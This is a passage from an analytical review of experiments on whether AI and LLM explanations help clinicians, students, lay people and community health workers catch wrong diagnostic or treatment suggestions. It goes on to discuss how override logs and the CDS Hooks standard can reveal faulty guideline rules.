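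One of the sample explanations resembles a rule trace. It recommends a cholesterol drug for a 68-year-old man and lists his test results beside the recommended limits, such as a triglyceride level of 5.9 against a limit of 1.7. But the student had already read the same figures in the case description and had no patient to examine or question, so she could check the explanation only against her own knowledge of the drugs. The experiment therefore shows how a clinician responds to a well-organised reason when she has no information about the patient beyond the record.

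Khanna and colleagues also varied how the AI expressed its advice. Some students saw a single recommendation, and others saw its top two choices with percentages, such as 70 per cent for one drug and 30 per cent for another. When the advice was wrong, adding reasons lowered students' scores by 6.6 points in the percentage format and 3.1 points in the single format. Khanna and colleagues conclude that stating uncertainty backfires when reasons accompany it.

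| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| One recommendation | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| Two choices with percentages | 18.2% | 11.6% |

Students who saw percentages and reasons still did better when the advice was wrong than students who saw a single recommendation, with or without reasons. The percentages protected them, perhaps partly because the second choice was sometimes the right drug, but adding reasons removed a little under half of that protection.

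### The net effect of an explanation

Khanna's results contain a gain and a loss, and whether the explanations help on average depends on how often the AI is right. In the earlier formula, accuracy = *p* × *A* + (1 − *p*) × *R*, an explanation like this raises *A*, the score on right suggestions, and lowers *R*, the score on wrong ones. Subtracting the accuracy without it from the accuracy with it leaves

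net effect = (share right × gain when right) − (share wrong × loss when wrong)

For Khanna's students, this is 0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9, or 4.6 − 1.3, which is a net gain of 3.3 points. Setting the net effect to zero gives the accuracy at which the explanation stops paying for itself:

break-even share right = loss when wrong ÷ (gain when right + loss when wrong)

Here the break-even accuracy is 4.9 ÷ 11.2, or about 44 per cent. Few hospitals would install software that is wrong more often than it is right, so explanations like these would nearly always produce a net gain. If the AI were right 95 per cent of the time and the gain and loss stayed the same, the net gain would be 5.7 points, but students would still do a third worse whenever the AI was wrong. Both the gain and the loss would probably change, because people may come to trust very accurate software more.

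The formula also treats all mistakes as equally serious. Suppose accepting a wrong suggestion does ten times as much harm as losing the benefit of a right one, as it might if the suggestion is penicillin for an allergic child. The loss then counts as 49 points instead of 4.9, and the AI has to be right 89 per cent of the time for the explanations to break even. At GPT-4o's accuracy of 73 per cent, the explanations do net harm once accepting a wrong suggestion is more than about three and a half times as harmful as losing the benefit of a right one.

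The averages also don't show the large differences between students. Khanna and colleagues grouped the students by how good their first answers were and how sure they were of those answers.

| Students | Gain when AI right | Loss when AI wrong | Net effect | Break-even share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6.3 | 4.9 | +3.3 | 44% |
| Good first answers, unsure | 3.6 | 12.4 | −0.7 | 78% |
| Poor first answers, confident | 14.9 | 3.7 | +9.9 | 20% |

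This part of the analysis was exploratory, and two figures in the lower rows (the gain of 3.6 and the loss of 3.7) are not statistically significant. Still, the same explanations seem to have helped one group a lot and slightly harmed another.

Khanna and colleagues therefore propose showing reasons only to the weaker half of clinicians. They put the benefit at 4.7 points, compared with 3.3 for showing reasons to everyone. But the 4.7-point figure appears to be the average gain for the half who would see reasons. The other half would gain nothing, so the average across all clinicians would be about 2.4 points. The paper's figures support withholding reasons only from people who give good answers but doubt them, and the average benefit of doing so would be small.

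They also propose explaining only the suggestions in which the AI is most confident. In the experiment, those suggestions were right 74.4 per cent of the time, compared with 73.4 per cent for all suggestions, so the model's confidence was almost no help in telling good advice from bad.

### Step-by-step reasons and lists of diagnoses

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable result in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They recruited 101 US radiologists with an average of nearly 14 years of medical experience. Each radiologist read short descriptions of the same 20 patients, taken from a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, looked at one or two CT or MRI images for each patient, and typed a diagnosis. One group worked without an LLM. The other three groups saw GPT-4's output as either a standard answer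 with at most a brief reason, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

| Format | Radiologists | LLM's diagnosis right | Gain over no LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard answer | 24 | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) |
| List of five | 30 | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 points (not significant) |
| Step-by-step reasons | 23 | 80% | 12.2 points |

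Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors identify and correct an LLM's errors. They also report how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the LLM, which tests that claim more directly.

| Radiologists who followed the LLM | Standard answer | List of five | Step-by-step reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and explanation both right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
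| Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Diagnosis wrong, explanation right | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
| Diagnosis and explanation both wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

When the diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the LLM 30.4 per cent of the time with step-by-step reasons and 30.6 per cent of the time with the standard answer. The longer reasoning did not help them reject bad advice, but it didn't lead them to accept more of it either, as happened with Khanna's students. The clearest difference between the two formats is in the second row, where the LLM reached the right diagnosis with a faulty explanation. Radiologists followed this advice more often when it came with step-by-step reasons. That improved their accuracy, but it doesn't suggest that they checked the reasons carefully.

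If step-by-step reasoning caught no more errors than the standard answer, its gain of 12.2 points must have another source. Part of the gain comes from seeing any LLM diagnosis, because the comparison is with radiologists who had no LLM. Compared with the standard answer, the gain was 7.2 points (interval 0.3 to 14.2), and this difference was no longer significant at the 5 per cent level after adjustment for the radiologists' experience and skills.

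Some of those 7.2 points probably came from better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step made it more accurate, so it was right about 16 of the 20 patients instead of 15. Since radiologists followed correct advice about nine times in ten, one more correct answer could add up to 4.5 points to their average. The true figure is probably lower, because some radiologists would have made the correct diagnosis anyway.

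Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. When they adjusted for whether the LLM's diagnosis and explanation were right, step-by-step reasoning still performed best. They then looked only at patients for whom the LLM was equally right or wrong in every format. Accuracy was 94.0 per cent with step-by-step reasons, 95.8 per cent with the list, 89.6 per cent with the standard answer and 77.6 per cent with no LLM, and step-by-step reasons had no significant advantage. Spitzer and colleagues object that this comparison leaves out the patients for whom LLM support mattered most. Excluding them does reduce statistical power, but they are also the patients for whom one group received better advice than another.

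The figures for wrong advice rest on very few patients. The step-by-step version was 80 per cent accurate and gave wrong advice about four patients, which yields 92 decisions by 23 radiologists. The standard answer was wrong about five patients, and the first diagnosis on the list was wrong about seven. The list's first diagnosis was therefore wrong about at least three patients whom the step-by-step version got right, and its wrong diagnoses may simply have been more convincing.

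Even so, 80 per cent is a high rate of agreement with wrong advice. For three of the seven patients, the radiologists could see the right diagnosis second on the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five can look complete and stop a doctor from thinking of anything else. The wording may matter too. In the published example, the LLM labels its first choice the "best fit" and gives reasons against the other four. Fok and Weld had hoped that showing several options would leave users to weigh them, but here the LLM had already done the weighing. For the child with a cough, a screen that showed "cough or cold" beside "pneumonia" would need to present the evidence for each without favouring either.

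The LLM alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so a radiologist who accepted every step-by-step diagnosis would have beaten her group's average. On these 20 cases, the radiologists shown step-by-step reasons lost more right answers than they gained by overruling the LLM. However, the quiz gave them less information than they would have in a hospital, where they could look through the whole scan and call the referring doctor.

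### Why the results disagree

Reviews of the wider literature are also inconclusive. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) covers 13 studies of whether explanations changed clinicians' performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) covers 51 studies and rates only eight as having a low risk of bias.

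The results also depend heavily on what each study used as its comparison. The imaging review describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans in three stages. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent without AI, 87.7 per cent with an AI prediction, and 88.5 per cent when a heat map was added to the prediction. The AI with its explanation therefore added 6 points over no AI, but the explanation itself added only 0.8, which was not significant. Spitzer's 12.2 points also comes from a comparison with no AI, so it does not measure what the explanation added.

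The share of wrong suggestions in a test also matters. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports a benefit from a test in which all of the AI's advice was correct. When all the advice is correct, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will raise their accuracy, including explanations that would also lead them to accept wrong advice. Overall accuracy scores can hide the same problem. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), explanations raised dermatologists' accuracy by 2.8 points over AI advice alone, but this gain could come entirely from accepting more correct advice.

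The difference in tasks probably explains much of the contrast between the students and the radiologists. A radiologist can check the scan for the mass the LLM describes, and has years of experience doing so. The students had the same text as the LLM and less knowledge of the drugs. This fits Fok and Weld's view that explanations help when people can check them, but the comparison is weak evidence because the two groups differed in so many ways.

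Format seems to matter, but no format has been consistently best. In Kayser's experiment, participants handled wrong suggestions worse with written reasons than with heat maps, but the heat maps in Jabbour's study helped little. Step-by-step text did not mislead the radiologists when the LLM was wrong, but similar text misled the students. Choosing a display for a clinic on this evidence would be rash without testing it with the clinic's own workers.

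My own tally would be that the experiments agree on one side of the table.

### Testing a guideline tool

None of these experiments involved software that applies a coded guideline. None tested whether participants who saw the rule behind a suggestion caught more misapplications than those who did not.

The clinicians in these experiments worked from a case description or an image and could not question a mother or check a vaccination card. The experiments tested whether people can spot bad medical reasoning, while a nurse with a rule trace mostly has to notice when the system has applied a sound rule to the wrong facts.

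One treatment experiment, *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026), did alter the explanations. Clinicians chose insulin doses with the help of a trained model, and for ten cases the researchers shuffled the reasons so that they no longer made sense. Ten cases are too few to settle much. The experiment also tested whether bad reasons mislead doctors, not whether doctors catch a wrong suggestion that comes with good reasons, as in the case of the allergic child.

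A direct test would give two groups of nurses the same app but show the trace to only one group. Researchers could hire actors to play the mothers, since they could not plant errors in the care of real children. One actor would carry a card showing that her baby is ten months old, while the app would list the age as 14 months. Another would mention a bad reaction to penicillin only if the nurse asked. The app's suggestion would need to be right in most consultations, so that the nurses had no reason to distrust everything on the screen.

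Such a trial would have to be fairly large. If nurses rejected 40 per cent of wrong suggestions without the trace and 50 per cent with it, researchers would need nearly 400 wrong suggestions in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and more if each nurse handled several. By comparison, Spitzer's step-by-step group made 92 decisions on wrong advice. If the trial relied on naturally occurring errors, and these arose in 5 per cent of consultations, it would need almost 8,000 consultations per group.

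The researchers would also need to report each kind of error separately. A trace might help nurses notice a wrong age, but its list of satisfied conditions might make them less likely to ask about allergies. These effects could cancel out in a single rate for all wrong suggestions.

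## Does the answer change for workers with less training?

Doctors and medical students made up nearly all the participants in those experiments, while many users of guideline software have only a few weeks' training. These users have more to gain from an explanation, because they may not know the threshold for fast breathing until the screen shows it. But they also have less knowledge to check an explanation against, so a bad reason may convince them more easily.

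Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared people with different amounts of training in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, a study of skin disease that tested 623 members of the public, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students. *Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, gives rounded results that agree with the preprint.

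### Lay people and fluent reasons

The members of the public looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed a harmless mole or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Beforehand, they had a short lesson on the warning signs, such as an uneven border, and two practice questions. For each photograph, a model gave a prediction and its level of confidence. One group saw only that. The others also saw a heat map, some similar photographs with the same label, or a few lines of reasons from GPT-4V, an LLM that can interpret images. The model was right about ten of each person's 12 photographs.

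| Change in accuracy, in points | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With LLM reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The LLM's reasons produced the largest gain, 13.4 points, when the model was right, and the largest loss, 21.1 points, when it was wrong. The average still rose by about 7.7 points, or (10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) ÷ 12, because the model was right five times as often as it was wrong.

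Compared with the bare prediction, the reasons added 4.8 points when the AI was right and took away 6.5 when it was wrong. The formula for the net effect of an explanation gives a gain of 2.9 points. The gains and losses would cancel out if the AI were right 58 per cent of the time, whereas the equivalent figure for Khanna's medical students was 44 per cent. The harm is better established than the gain. After adjustment for differences between participants, the extra loss from LLM reasons was 4.8 points (95 per cent interval 0.3 to 9.3), but the overall differences between the four displays were not statistically significant.

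Average accuracy also doesn't show which mistakes people stopped making. Across all four displays, AI help raised accuracy by 11.1 points on harmless moles and 6.1 points overall. Half of the photographs showed melanoma, so accuracy on melanomas must have risen by only about one point. The help mostly reduced false alarms, which is useful, but a false alarm and a missed cancer count equally in the average.

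GPT-4V explained diagnoses that another model had made. The researchers sent it each photograph with the other model's answer, right or wrong, and told it to justify that answer briefly and list only criteria it was certain of. It had no information about how the other model had reached the answer, so its reasons were not faithful explanations. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions may have made its tone unusually confident.

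The text rarely described signs that were absent from the photograph. More often it presented an ambiguous feature as evidence for the diagnosis. In one case the model mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation cited the mismatch between the mole's two halves. Someone who has seen very few moles and learned ten minutes ago that asymmetry is a warning sign can hardly dispute that explanation.

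A community health worker may be in a similar position with chest indrawing. She knows it matters and has practised looking for it, but she may have seen few real cases. If an LLM tells her a child's chest is drawing in, she may start to see it. She can more easily defend her measurement of the breathing rate because she can count again.

### Whether the doctors really resisted

The primary care physicians, who had six years' experience on average, had a much harder task. They looked at photographs of many different skin conditions, with no patient history, and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each. The AI was right about four times in five. Without it, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5 per cent of the time, and its help raised that by 21.5 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, its advice made almost no difference to their accuracy, whether or not it came with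 reasons.

Columbia DBMI presents this as expertise protecting doctors from bad advice. Xu plausibly argues that experts test an explanation against what they already know, while beginners treat it as part of the evidence.

However, the doctors' accuracy started at 11.5 per cent, so it had little room to fall. If a doctor would have typed a wrong diagnosis anyway and types the AI's wrong diagnosis instead, she has followed bad advice but her score doesn't change. The public started at 69.7 per cent on a choice between two answers, so their over-reliance was much easier to detect.

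To address the difference in difficulty, Xu and colleagues gave the medical students the same task as the physicians. The students relied on the AI more. The researchers classed participants as "deferential" if they were right only when the AI was also right. After adjustment, deference was 6.7 points more common among students (interval 0.4 to 13.0).

That measure also reflects lack of skill. Each physician saw two or three cases that the AI got wrong. If every case were equally hard, a physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5 per cent of the time would have about a three in four chance of getting them all wrong, and would then look deferential. Students who knew less dermatology would look deferential even more often. The same problem affects the finding that deferential people had done worse before they saw any AI advice, because people who do poorly unaided are more likely to be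 labelled deferential. It seems reasonable that students were more easily led than physicians, but the study doesn't show by how much.

Other evidence suggests that experience gives only partial protection against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with the help of a simulated AI. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. Because the experiment compared right suggestions with wrong ones, it shows how strongly advice influences people but not what an explanation adds.

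### A difference that may be chance

Zewe's press article on the skin study, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, made the stronger claim that clinicians "performed best when given only a model's prediction". This is true of the averages, as physicians gained 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 with LLM reasons.

But the study had only about 38 physicians for each display, and the difference of 8.1 points was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). The interval runs from a loss of 20.7 points to a gain of 4.4, so the reasons could do serious harm or help a little. This result does not justify removing explanations from a clinic. With the LLM's reasons, physicians' confidence also matched their accuracy more closely than it did without AI, which is an apparent advantage.

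Whether people see the AI's answer before giving their own may also matter. Half of the participants answered before seeing the AI's answer, and half saw it first and later reconsidered with it hidden. Final accuracy was about the same either way. Among physicians who received LLM reasons, though, the share classed as deferential was 19 points higher when the AI's answer came first. That is a difference of about four people, since each combination of display and order had roughly 19 physicians. Among the public, the share rose by an average of 8.4 points, which was not significant after adjustment.

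Xu and colleagues call this clear evidence for letting the clinician answer first. That seems too strong, because the groups were small and the measure was doubtful. Answering first also brought no overall improvement in Schlicker's heart-sound trial.

### Misleading reasons and trained doctors

In two other trials, researchers deliberately gave people wrong advice. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, studied 111 medical students who had not yet begun their main clinical placements. The students answered 25 questions in the style of the US licensing exam. A third of them had no explanations, a third had correct AI explanations and a third had misleading ones, according to Solan's news report *Study* (2026).

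| | No explanation | Correct explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Wrong answers that matched the misleading explanation | 25% | 30% | 70% |
| Confidence, from 1 to 3 | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |

Multiplying the first two rows shows that students with misleading explanations chose the option those explanations favoured in about 64 per cent of all their answers, against 20 per cent for students with none. The explanations often combined true premises with a false conclusion, as a rule trace can when the rule does not account for an allergy. They also made students equally confident in right and wrong answers.

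Teng and colleagues conclude that misleading explanations do more harm than correct ones do good. It is strange, though, that the students followed the misleading explanations most of the time but gained only two points from the correct ones, since they had no obvious way to tell which were sound. Perhaps the misleading texts pointed more plainly to a particular option. If so, the imbalance comes partly from how the researchers wrote the texts, and it may not hold for a real LLM, which would state its answer whether right or wrong. The questions were also too hard for these students, since 21 per cent is about what they would score by guessing among five options.

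The second trial tested doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. NEJM Clinician reports that 44 of them worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70 per cent did. One group received advice without errors, while the other received advice that the researchers had altered in some cases to include serious errors.

According to the newsletter AI-Rx, the errors affected three of the six cases, and average scores were 84.9 per cent with sound advice and 73.3 per cent with flawed advice. The newsletter reports a fall of 14 points, but the two scores differ by 11.6, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain. If the whole loss came from the three flawed cases, scores on those cases fell by about 23 points on average.

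In the trial, 20 hours of training did not make doctors immune to wrong AI suggestions. The training may still have helped, but every doctor had taken the course, so there was no untrained group to compare them with. For a community health worker whose whole medical training lasted a few weeks, 20 hours on AI would be a large addition, and it would be worth finding out whether a shorter course on one particular app works better.

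These studies differ in whether they can separate the effect of a reason from the effect of the advice itself.

| Study | Did a group see the same advice without reasons? |
|---|---|
| Skin photographs: public, physicians and students | Yes, the group with the bare prediction |
| Exam questions: 111 students | Apparently not; the group without explanations seems to have had no AI answer either |
| Invented cases: 44 doctors | No; both groups could get full advice from ChatGPT |

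The registry entry for the doctors' trial, *Trust or Verify?*, confirms that the control group also received LLM recommendations. Only the skin study therefore tests whether people reject wrong advice less often when it comes with a reason. Members of the public did, but the results for physicians were inconclusive.

### Community health workers and a jaundice app

Community health workers have more medical training than the public but less than doctors. The 35 women whom Okolo and colleagues interviewed in rural Uttar Pradesh had done the job for 14 years on average, visiting homes to advise on family planning and care for mothers and newborns. Twenty-eight had at most a high school education. None used a computer, about three quarters had a smartphone, and most had never heard of AI.

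The researchers gave each worker a tablet and a life-size baby doll coloured yellow. She photographed the doll, and a mock-up of an app showed a diagnosis of jaundice and its severity. The app contained no AI, and the researchers had chosen the result in advance. It then displayed two kinds of explanation. One shaded the parts of the baby's body that had supposedly influenced the result. The other showed a copy of the photograph for each level of severity, with coloured squares marking the evidence for and against that level.

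The workers understood what the app was for but not how it worked. Some compared it to a thermometer or a blood pressure monitor, which they also used without knowing what happened inside. That comparison led them to treat the app's result as a measurement. One worker said that "a machine can never be wrong".

Nearly all of them misread the displays, and they did so in reasonable ways:

- A scale beside the picture showed how much each area had influenced the result. Only one worker of the 35 could use it. Another saw that three quarters of it was yellow and concluded that the child had jaundice in three parts out of four.
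- Several workers took the copies of the photograph for a story about one baby getting sicker, or for several babies.
- One worker read "95% confidence" as a body temperature of 95 degrees Fahrenheit, then became confused when the next figures were 3 and 2.
- The app shaded some areas grey because they had counted against the result. A worker who saw a grey face thought the baby had dark skin.

The workers had learned from public health posters that green means safe, yellow means a warning and red means danger, and they applied the same code to the displays. The researchers had already replaced the red in the original displays for this reason. When the researchers removed colour and drew labelled circles round parts of the body, a few workers came close to the intended meaning. One explained correctly that the circled areas had contributed more to the result. Another still thought the stomach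 mattered most because it had the biggest circle.

The workers wanted to know which symptoms had led to the result. A rule trace comes closer to showing this than these displays did, because it lists signs the worker has checked herself, such as "cough: yes" and "breathing: fast". However, the workers' trouble with numbers and text would also make a trace harder for them to use.

### Seeing a problem and blaming oneself

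The most worrying finding is that some workers noticed an apparent contradiction in the coloured-squares display without help, and suggested either that the labels were wrong or that they themselves had misunderstood. The picture labelled "moderate" had more yellow squares than the one labelled "severe". This was correct, because the severe result depended on only the hands and feet.

Okolo and colleagues found that when an explanation went against a worker's intuition, she tended to doubt her own knowledge of jaundice rather than the app. Most workers already trusted the result, and explanations strengthened that trust even when workers could not follow them.

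Supporters of disclosure assume that a worker who sees "14 months" next to a ten-month-old will reject the suggestion. A worker with less training might instead wonder whether she has misread the card, or whether the app uses age in some way she doesn't understand. To reject the suggestion, she needs to notice the conflict and also believe that the software can be wrong.

The interviews could not show how often workers would reject a wrong suggestion, because every doll was yellow and the app always found jaundice. The workers may also have exaggerated their enthusiasm for explanations to be polite about the app, since they were talking to visiting researchers with a member of the partner organisation's staff in the room. A simple, inexpensive extension could measure whether explanations help workers reject wrong suggestions. It would include some dolls of a normal colour, have the app report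 severe jaundice for them, and show the explanation to only half of the workers.

### What the clinic studies counted

The questions in guideline software for childhood illness partly explain its classifications. A worker who has just entered each sign has some idea where the classification came from, even if the software doesn't display its reasoning. The comparison of four such tools by Beynon and colleagues did not establish what workers do when a tool is wrong.

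A trial of such a tool could easily miss misapplication if researchers used the app's records to check whether treatment followed the guideline. A nurse who entered 14 months for the 10-month-old and gave the dose for that age would appear to have treated the child correctly. The researchers would find the mistake only if somebody examined the child again or looked at the vaccination card. Better adherence to the guideline is a real benefit, but it measures how often workers accept suggestions that are mostly right.

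The Kenyan trial of LLM alerts comes closer, because experts judged the advice as well as the clinicians' response, but its totals don't show how often clinicians rejected wrong advice. Experts rated 92 per cent of the advice as sound, and clinicians did not follow 23 per cent at all. If both percentages refer to the same 1,000 alerts, about 80 were less than sound and clinicians dismissed 230. They might have dismissed all 80 doubtful alerts or none of them, but either way they dismissed at least 150 sound ones. Researchers would have to report the response to the doubtful alerts separately, and 80 alerts would give only a rough estimate of how often clinicians reject wrong advice. Measuring the effect of reasons would also require a group that saw the same alerts without reasons.

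The best evidence on whether reasons mislead less-trained people comes from members of the public looking at photographs of moles. The studies closest to clinical practice did not measure this.

### Language, literacy and time

The researchers in India translated the app into Hindi and found that the closest word to "predicted" also means "prophecy". One worker took it to mean that the app's diagnosis was uncertain and that a doctor would give the real one. Her misreading was safer than the intended message because it allowed for the app being wrong. But it was accidental, and another translation could just as easily have made the result sound final.

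A rule trace has an advantage for workers with less training because it uses a fixed set of sentences with the patient's values filled in. A health ministry can translate each sentence once and test it with a few workers in every language. An LLM writes new sentences for each patient, so reviewers can check samples but not every explanation before a worker reads it.

Workers may skip a seven-line trace even if they can read it. More than 60 per cent of the workers in India had finished high school, yet they looked at the pictures and skipped most of the text unless the interviewer asked them to read it. Many also ignored minus signs and decimal points, reading −0.000010 as 10. The whole numbers they use in their work should be easier, since the worker who took "95%" for a temperature was at least using a scale she knew. A picture of the child's age band with the breath count beneath it might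 work better than a table, and the app could read the key line aloud. These are guesses that need testing with workers.

A short display also suits a crowded clinic. The consultations in Kenya lasted a median of 11 minutes, and a check that is worthwhile when it takes a fluent reader ten seconds might take a slow reader a minute. For slower readers, it makes sense to show only the input that the result depends on, such as "Is this child under one year old?", and keep the full trace behind a button for a supervisor.

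### Authority to disagree

A worker who is sure the app is wrong may still lack the authority to say so, whereas people already accept a hospital doctor's authority to override a suggestion. The women in Uttar Pradesh worked in strongly patriarchal communities where others undervalued their work, and they were used to leaving the interpretation of detailed test reports to doctors. They also hoped the app would make families trust them more, and contradicting it in front of a mother would put that trust at risk.

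US and European rules differ on whether a worker with less training can count as the person who reviews the software, but neither set of rules gives her the confidence to overrule it. Employers can do more, for example by promising in writing that nobody will punish workers for questioning a suggestion in good faith.

Software can also give a worker easier options than rejecting a suggestion outright. Okolo and colleagues propose studying what workers already do when a rapid diagnostic test gives an unclear result. They might repeat the test, rely on the patient's symptoms or send the patient to a clinic. An app could offer similar choices beside its suggestion, such as counting the breaths again, checking the card or calling the nurse. A worker who thinks 44 breaths a minute is normal for the baby she is examining could then ask for help without declaring the app wrong.

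Calling the nurse takes the time of someone who is probably busy, and sending the child to a clinic may mean a day's travel for the family. Workers who do either for most children are no longer using the app's good advice. A trial should therefore count calls and referrals separately from acceptance and rejection, and record how often a call or referral led to the right treatment.

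## What override logs reveal and what they miss

A nurse who rejects a wrong suggestion protects one child. If the rule itself is wrong, the app will keep making the same suggestion in every clinic that uses it, and she cannot know that colleagues elsewhere have been rejecting it too. The hospital or health ministry that runs the software can find out by comparing all their decisions, which is a reason to give it a share of the oversight. Less then depends on each worker, because even if most accept a bad suggestion, the few rejections may show enough of a pattern for someone to trace the cause and correct the rule for everyone.

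### What an entry should hold

A log that records only "suggestion rejected" can show that something is wrong but not what. For the 10-month-old whose age the worker entered as 14 months, a useful entry would look something like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule and version | Pneumonia rule, version 3 |
| Guideline and version | WHO, IMCI chart booklet, 2014 |
| Inputs used | Age 14 months, typed. Breathing rate 44, typed. Wheeze "no", form default |
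| Suggestion and reason shown | Amoxicillin, two tablets twice a day. Full rule trace |
| Worker's action | Rejected. Sent home with a soothing remedy |
| Reason given | "Card says 10 months" |

The version numbers let a reviewer see whether overrides began when a programmer changed the rule, and whether they stopped after a fix. With the inputs, she can rerun the rule and sort the overrides by age, breathing rate or clinic. The software should save the inputs it had when the suggestion appeared. If the nurse corrects the age a minute later and the log keeps only the corrected figure, the reviewer won't be able to see why the software made the suggestion.

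Each override log entry should include the reason the worker was shown, because workers may respond differently to a suggestion alone than to a full trace. The software already has most of this information when it builds a trace, so the extra cost is mainly in storing it, sending it and paying someone to read it.

### How CDS Hooks carries the record

HL7, which writes standards for exchanging health data, publishes *CDS Hooks*, a standard for passing suggestions and the responses to them between a health record system and a separate decision support service. At set points in a consultation, such as when a doctor opens a patient's chart or signs an order, the record system sends the patient's details to the service. The service replies with "cards", each containing a piece of advice.

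A card names its source, and HL7's fullest example gives a label ("Zika Virus Management"), a web link, an icon and a topic. The example has no separate version number, so a developer who wants to cite an edition or a page would have to put it in the label or the link. The card can also list override reasons for the doctor to choose from, such as "Contraindicated" or "Patient refused". HL7 does not prescribe a standard list, which makes it harder to compare logs from different hospitals.

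When the doctor responds to the card, the record system can send the service a feedback message with the card's identifier, the outcome (accepted or overridden), the time, and any reason the doctor chose or comment she typed. The message has no field for the rule's version or the patient's values, so the service has to save those when it issues the card and use the identifier to match them to the feedback.

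HL7's *Change Log* records that version 1.0 of the standard dropped an earlier feedback channel "pending further implementation experience", and that version 2.0 introduced the present one along with override reasons. Feedback is optional, and the draft of version 3.0 still lets a doctor override a card without giving a reason, according to HL7's *Definitions for the CDSHooksFeedback logical model*.

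The largest gap concerns cards that doctors ignore. If a doctor doesn't touch a card, the record system sends nothing, partly because she may still act on it later. The logs therefore don't record the opinion of a doctor who has learned to ignore a bad suggestion.

An app that runs its own rules on a tablet, as many childhood illness tools do, doesn't need a standard for calling a separate service. Its developers could still copy the standard's fields and have the app store the entries until the tablet reconnects.

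### A wrong threshold in an invented log

Suppose a programmer sets the threshold for fast breathing at 40 breaths a minute for every child from 2 months to 5 years, forgetting that it is 50 for those under 12 months. The app then suggests amoxicillin for babies who breathe 40 to 49 times a minute and have only a cold. The figures below are invented and cover 100 workers over three months.

| Age | Pneumonia suggestions | Overrides | Override rate |
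|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 11 months | 600 | 108 | 18% |
| 12 to 23 months | 500 | 20 | 4% |
| 24 to 59 months | 700 | 28 | 4% |

On average, each worker saw six of these suggestions for babies and rejected one, too few for anyone to think worth reporting. Across all the clinics, though, workers rejected the suggestion more than four times as often for babies as for older children. They may have been reluctant to give babies antibiotics. A reviewer can test this explanation by using the breathing rates in the log to divide the babies into two groups.

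| Breathing rate, 2 to 11 months | Pneumonia suggestions | Overrides | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 49 | 240 | 96 | 40% |
| 50 or more | 360 | 12 | 3% |

The overrides cluster exactly where the code and the booklet disagree. The person reviewing the log opens the booklet, finds the threshold of 50 and has the rule corrected. The log exposed the fault even though over-reliance was common, with workers accepting 144 of the 240 wrong suggestions.

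The error would have been harder to find in the logs if fewer workers had been alert. If they had rejected only 24 of the 240, the overall rate for babies would be 6 per cent against 4 per cent for older children, a gap that could be chance. Dividing the babies by breathing rate would still show 10 per cent against 3, which chance would rarely produce. This comparison is the practical reason for logging inputs such as breathing rate. If every worker depended on the app for the threshold, there might be no overrides to analyse. A trace that showed the coded threshold next to the booklet's would give these workers a reason to object, and any overrides they made would then appear in the institution's log.

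### Reading what doctors type

The best-known study of real override comments is *Cranky comments* (Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues, 2018). It began by accident, when a student reviewing overrides at Partners HealthCare, a hospital network in Boston, noticed that some doctors sounded furious. Colleagues looked into a sample of the rules that had provoked these comments and found that some were broken. *Cranky comments* then examined the network's rules systematically.

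Between May 2015 and March 2017, 282 rules produced at least one alert. The study examined the 120 rules with ten or more comments. For each, a reviewer read up to 50 comments chosen at random, 4,868 in all, and checked them against the patient's chart and the rule's logic. She classed a rule as broken if it had produced at least one alert contrary to its stated logic. If the logic worked as stated but left out an important fact in the chart, she classed the rule as "not broken, but could be improved". A second reviewer then assessed her findings.

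Of the 120 rules, 62 were broken, 13 could be improved and 45 were not broken. The 75 faulty rules, meaning those in the first two groups, made up 27 per cent of all the rules that had produced an alert, much more than the researchers expected. One bad alert was enough for a rule to count as faulty, so the figure doesn't mean that a quarter of alerts were wrong. The researchers did not investigate the 162 rules with fewer than ten comments, some of which may also have been broken.

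Three of the cases show how much a short comment can help:

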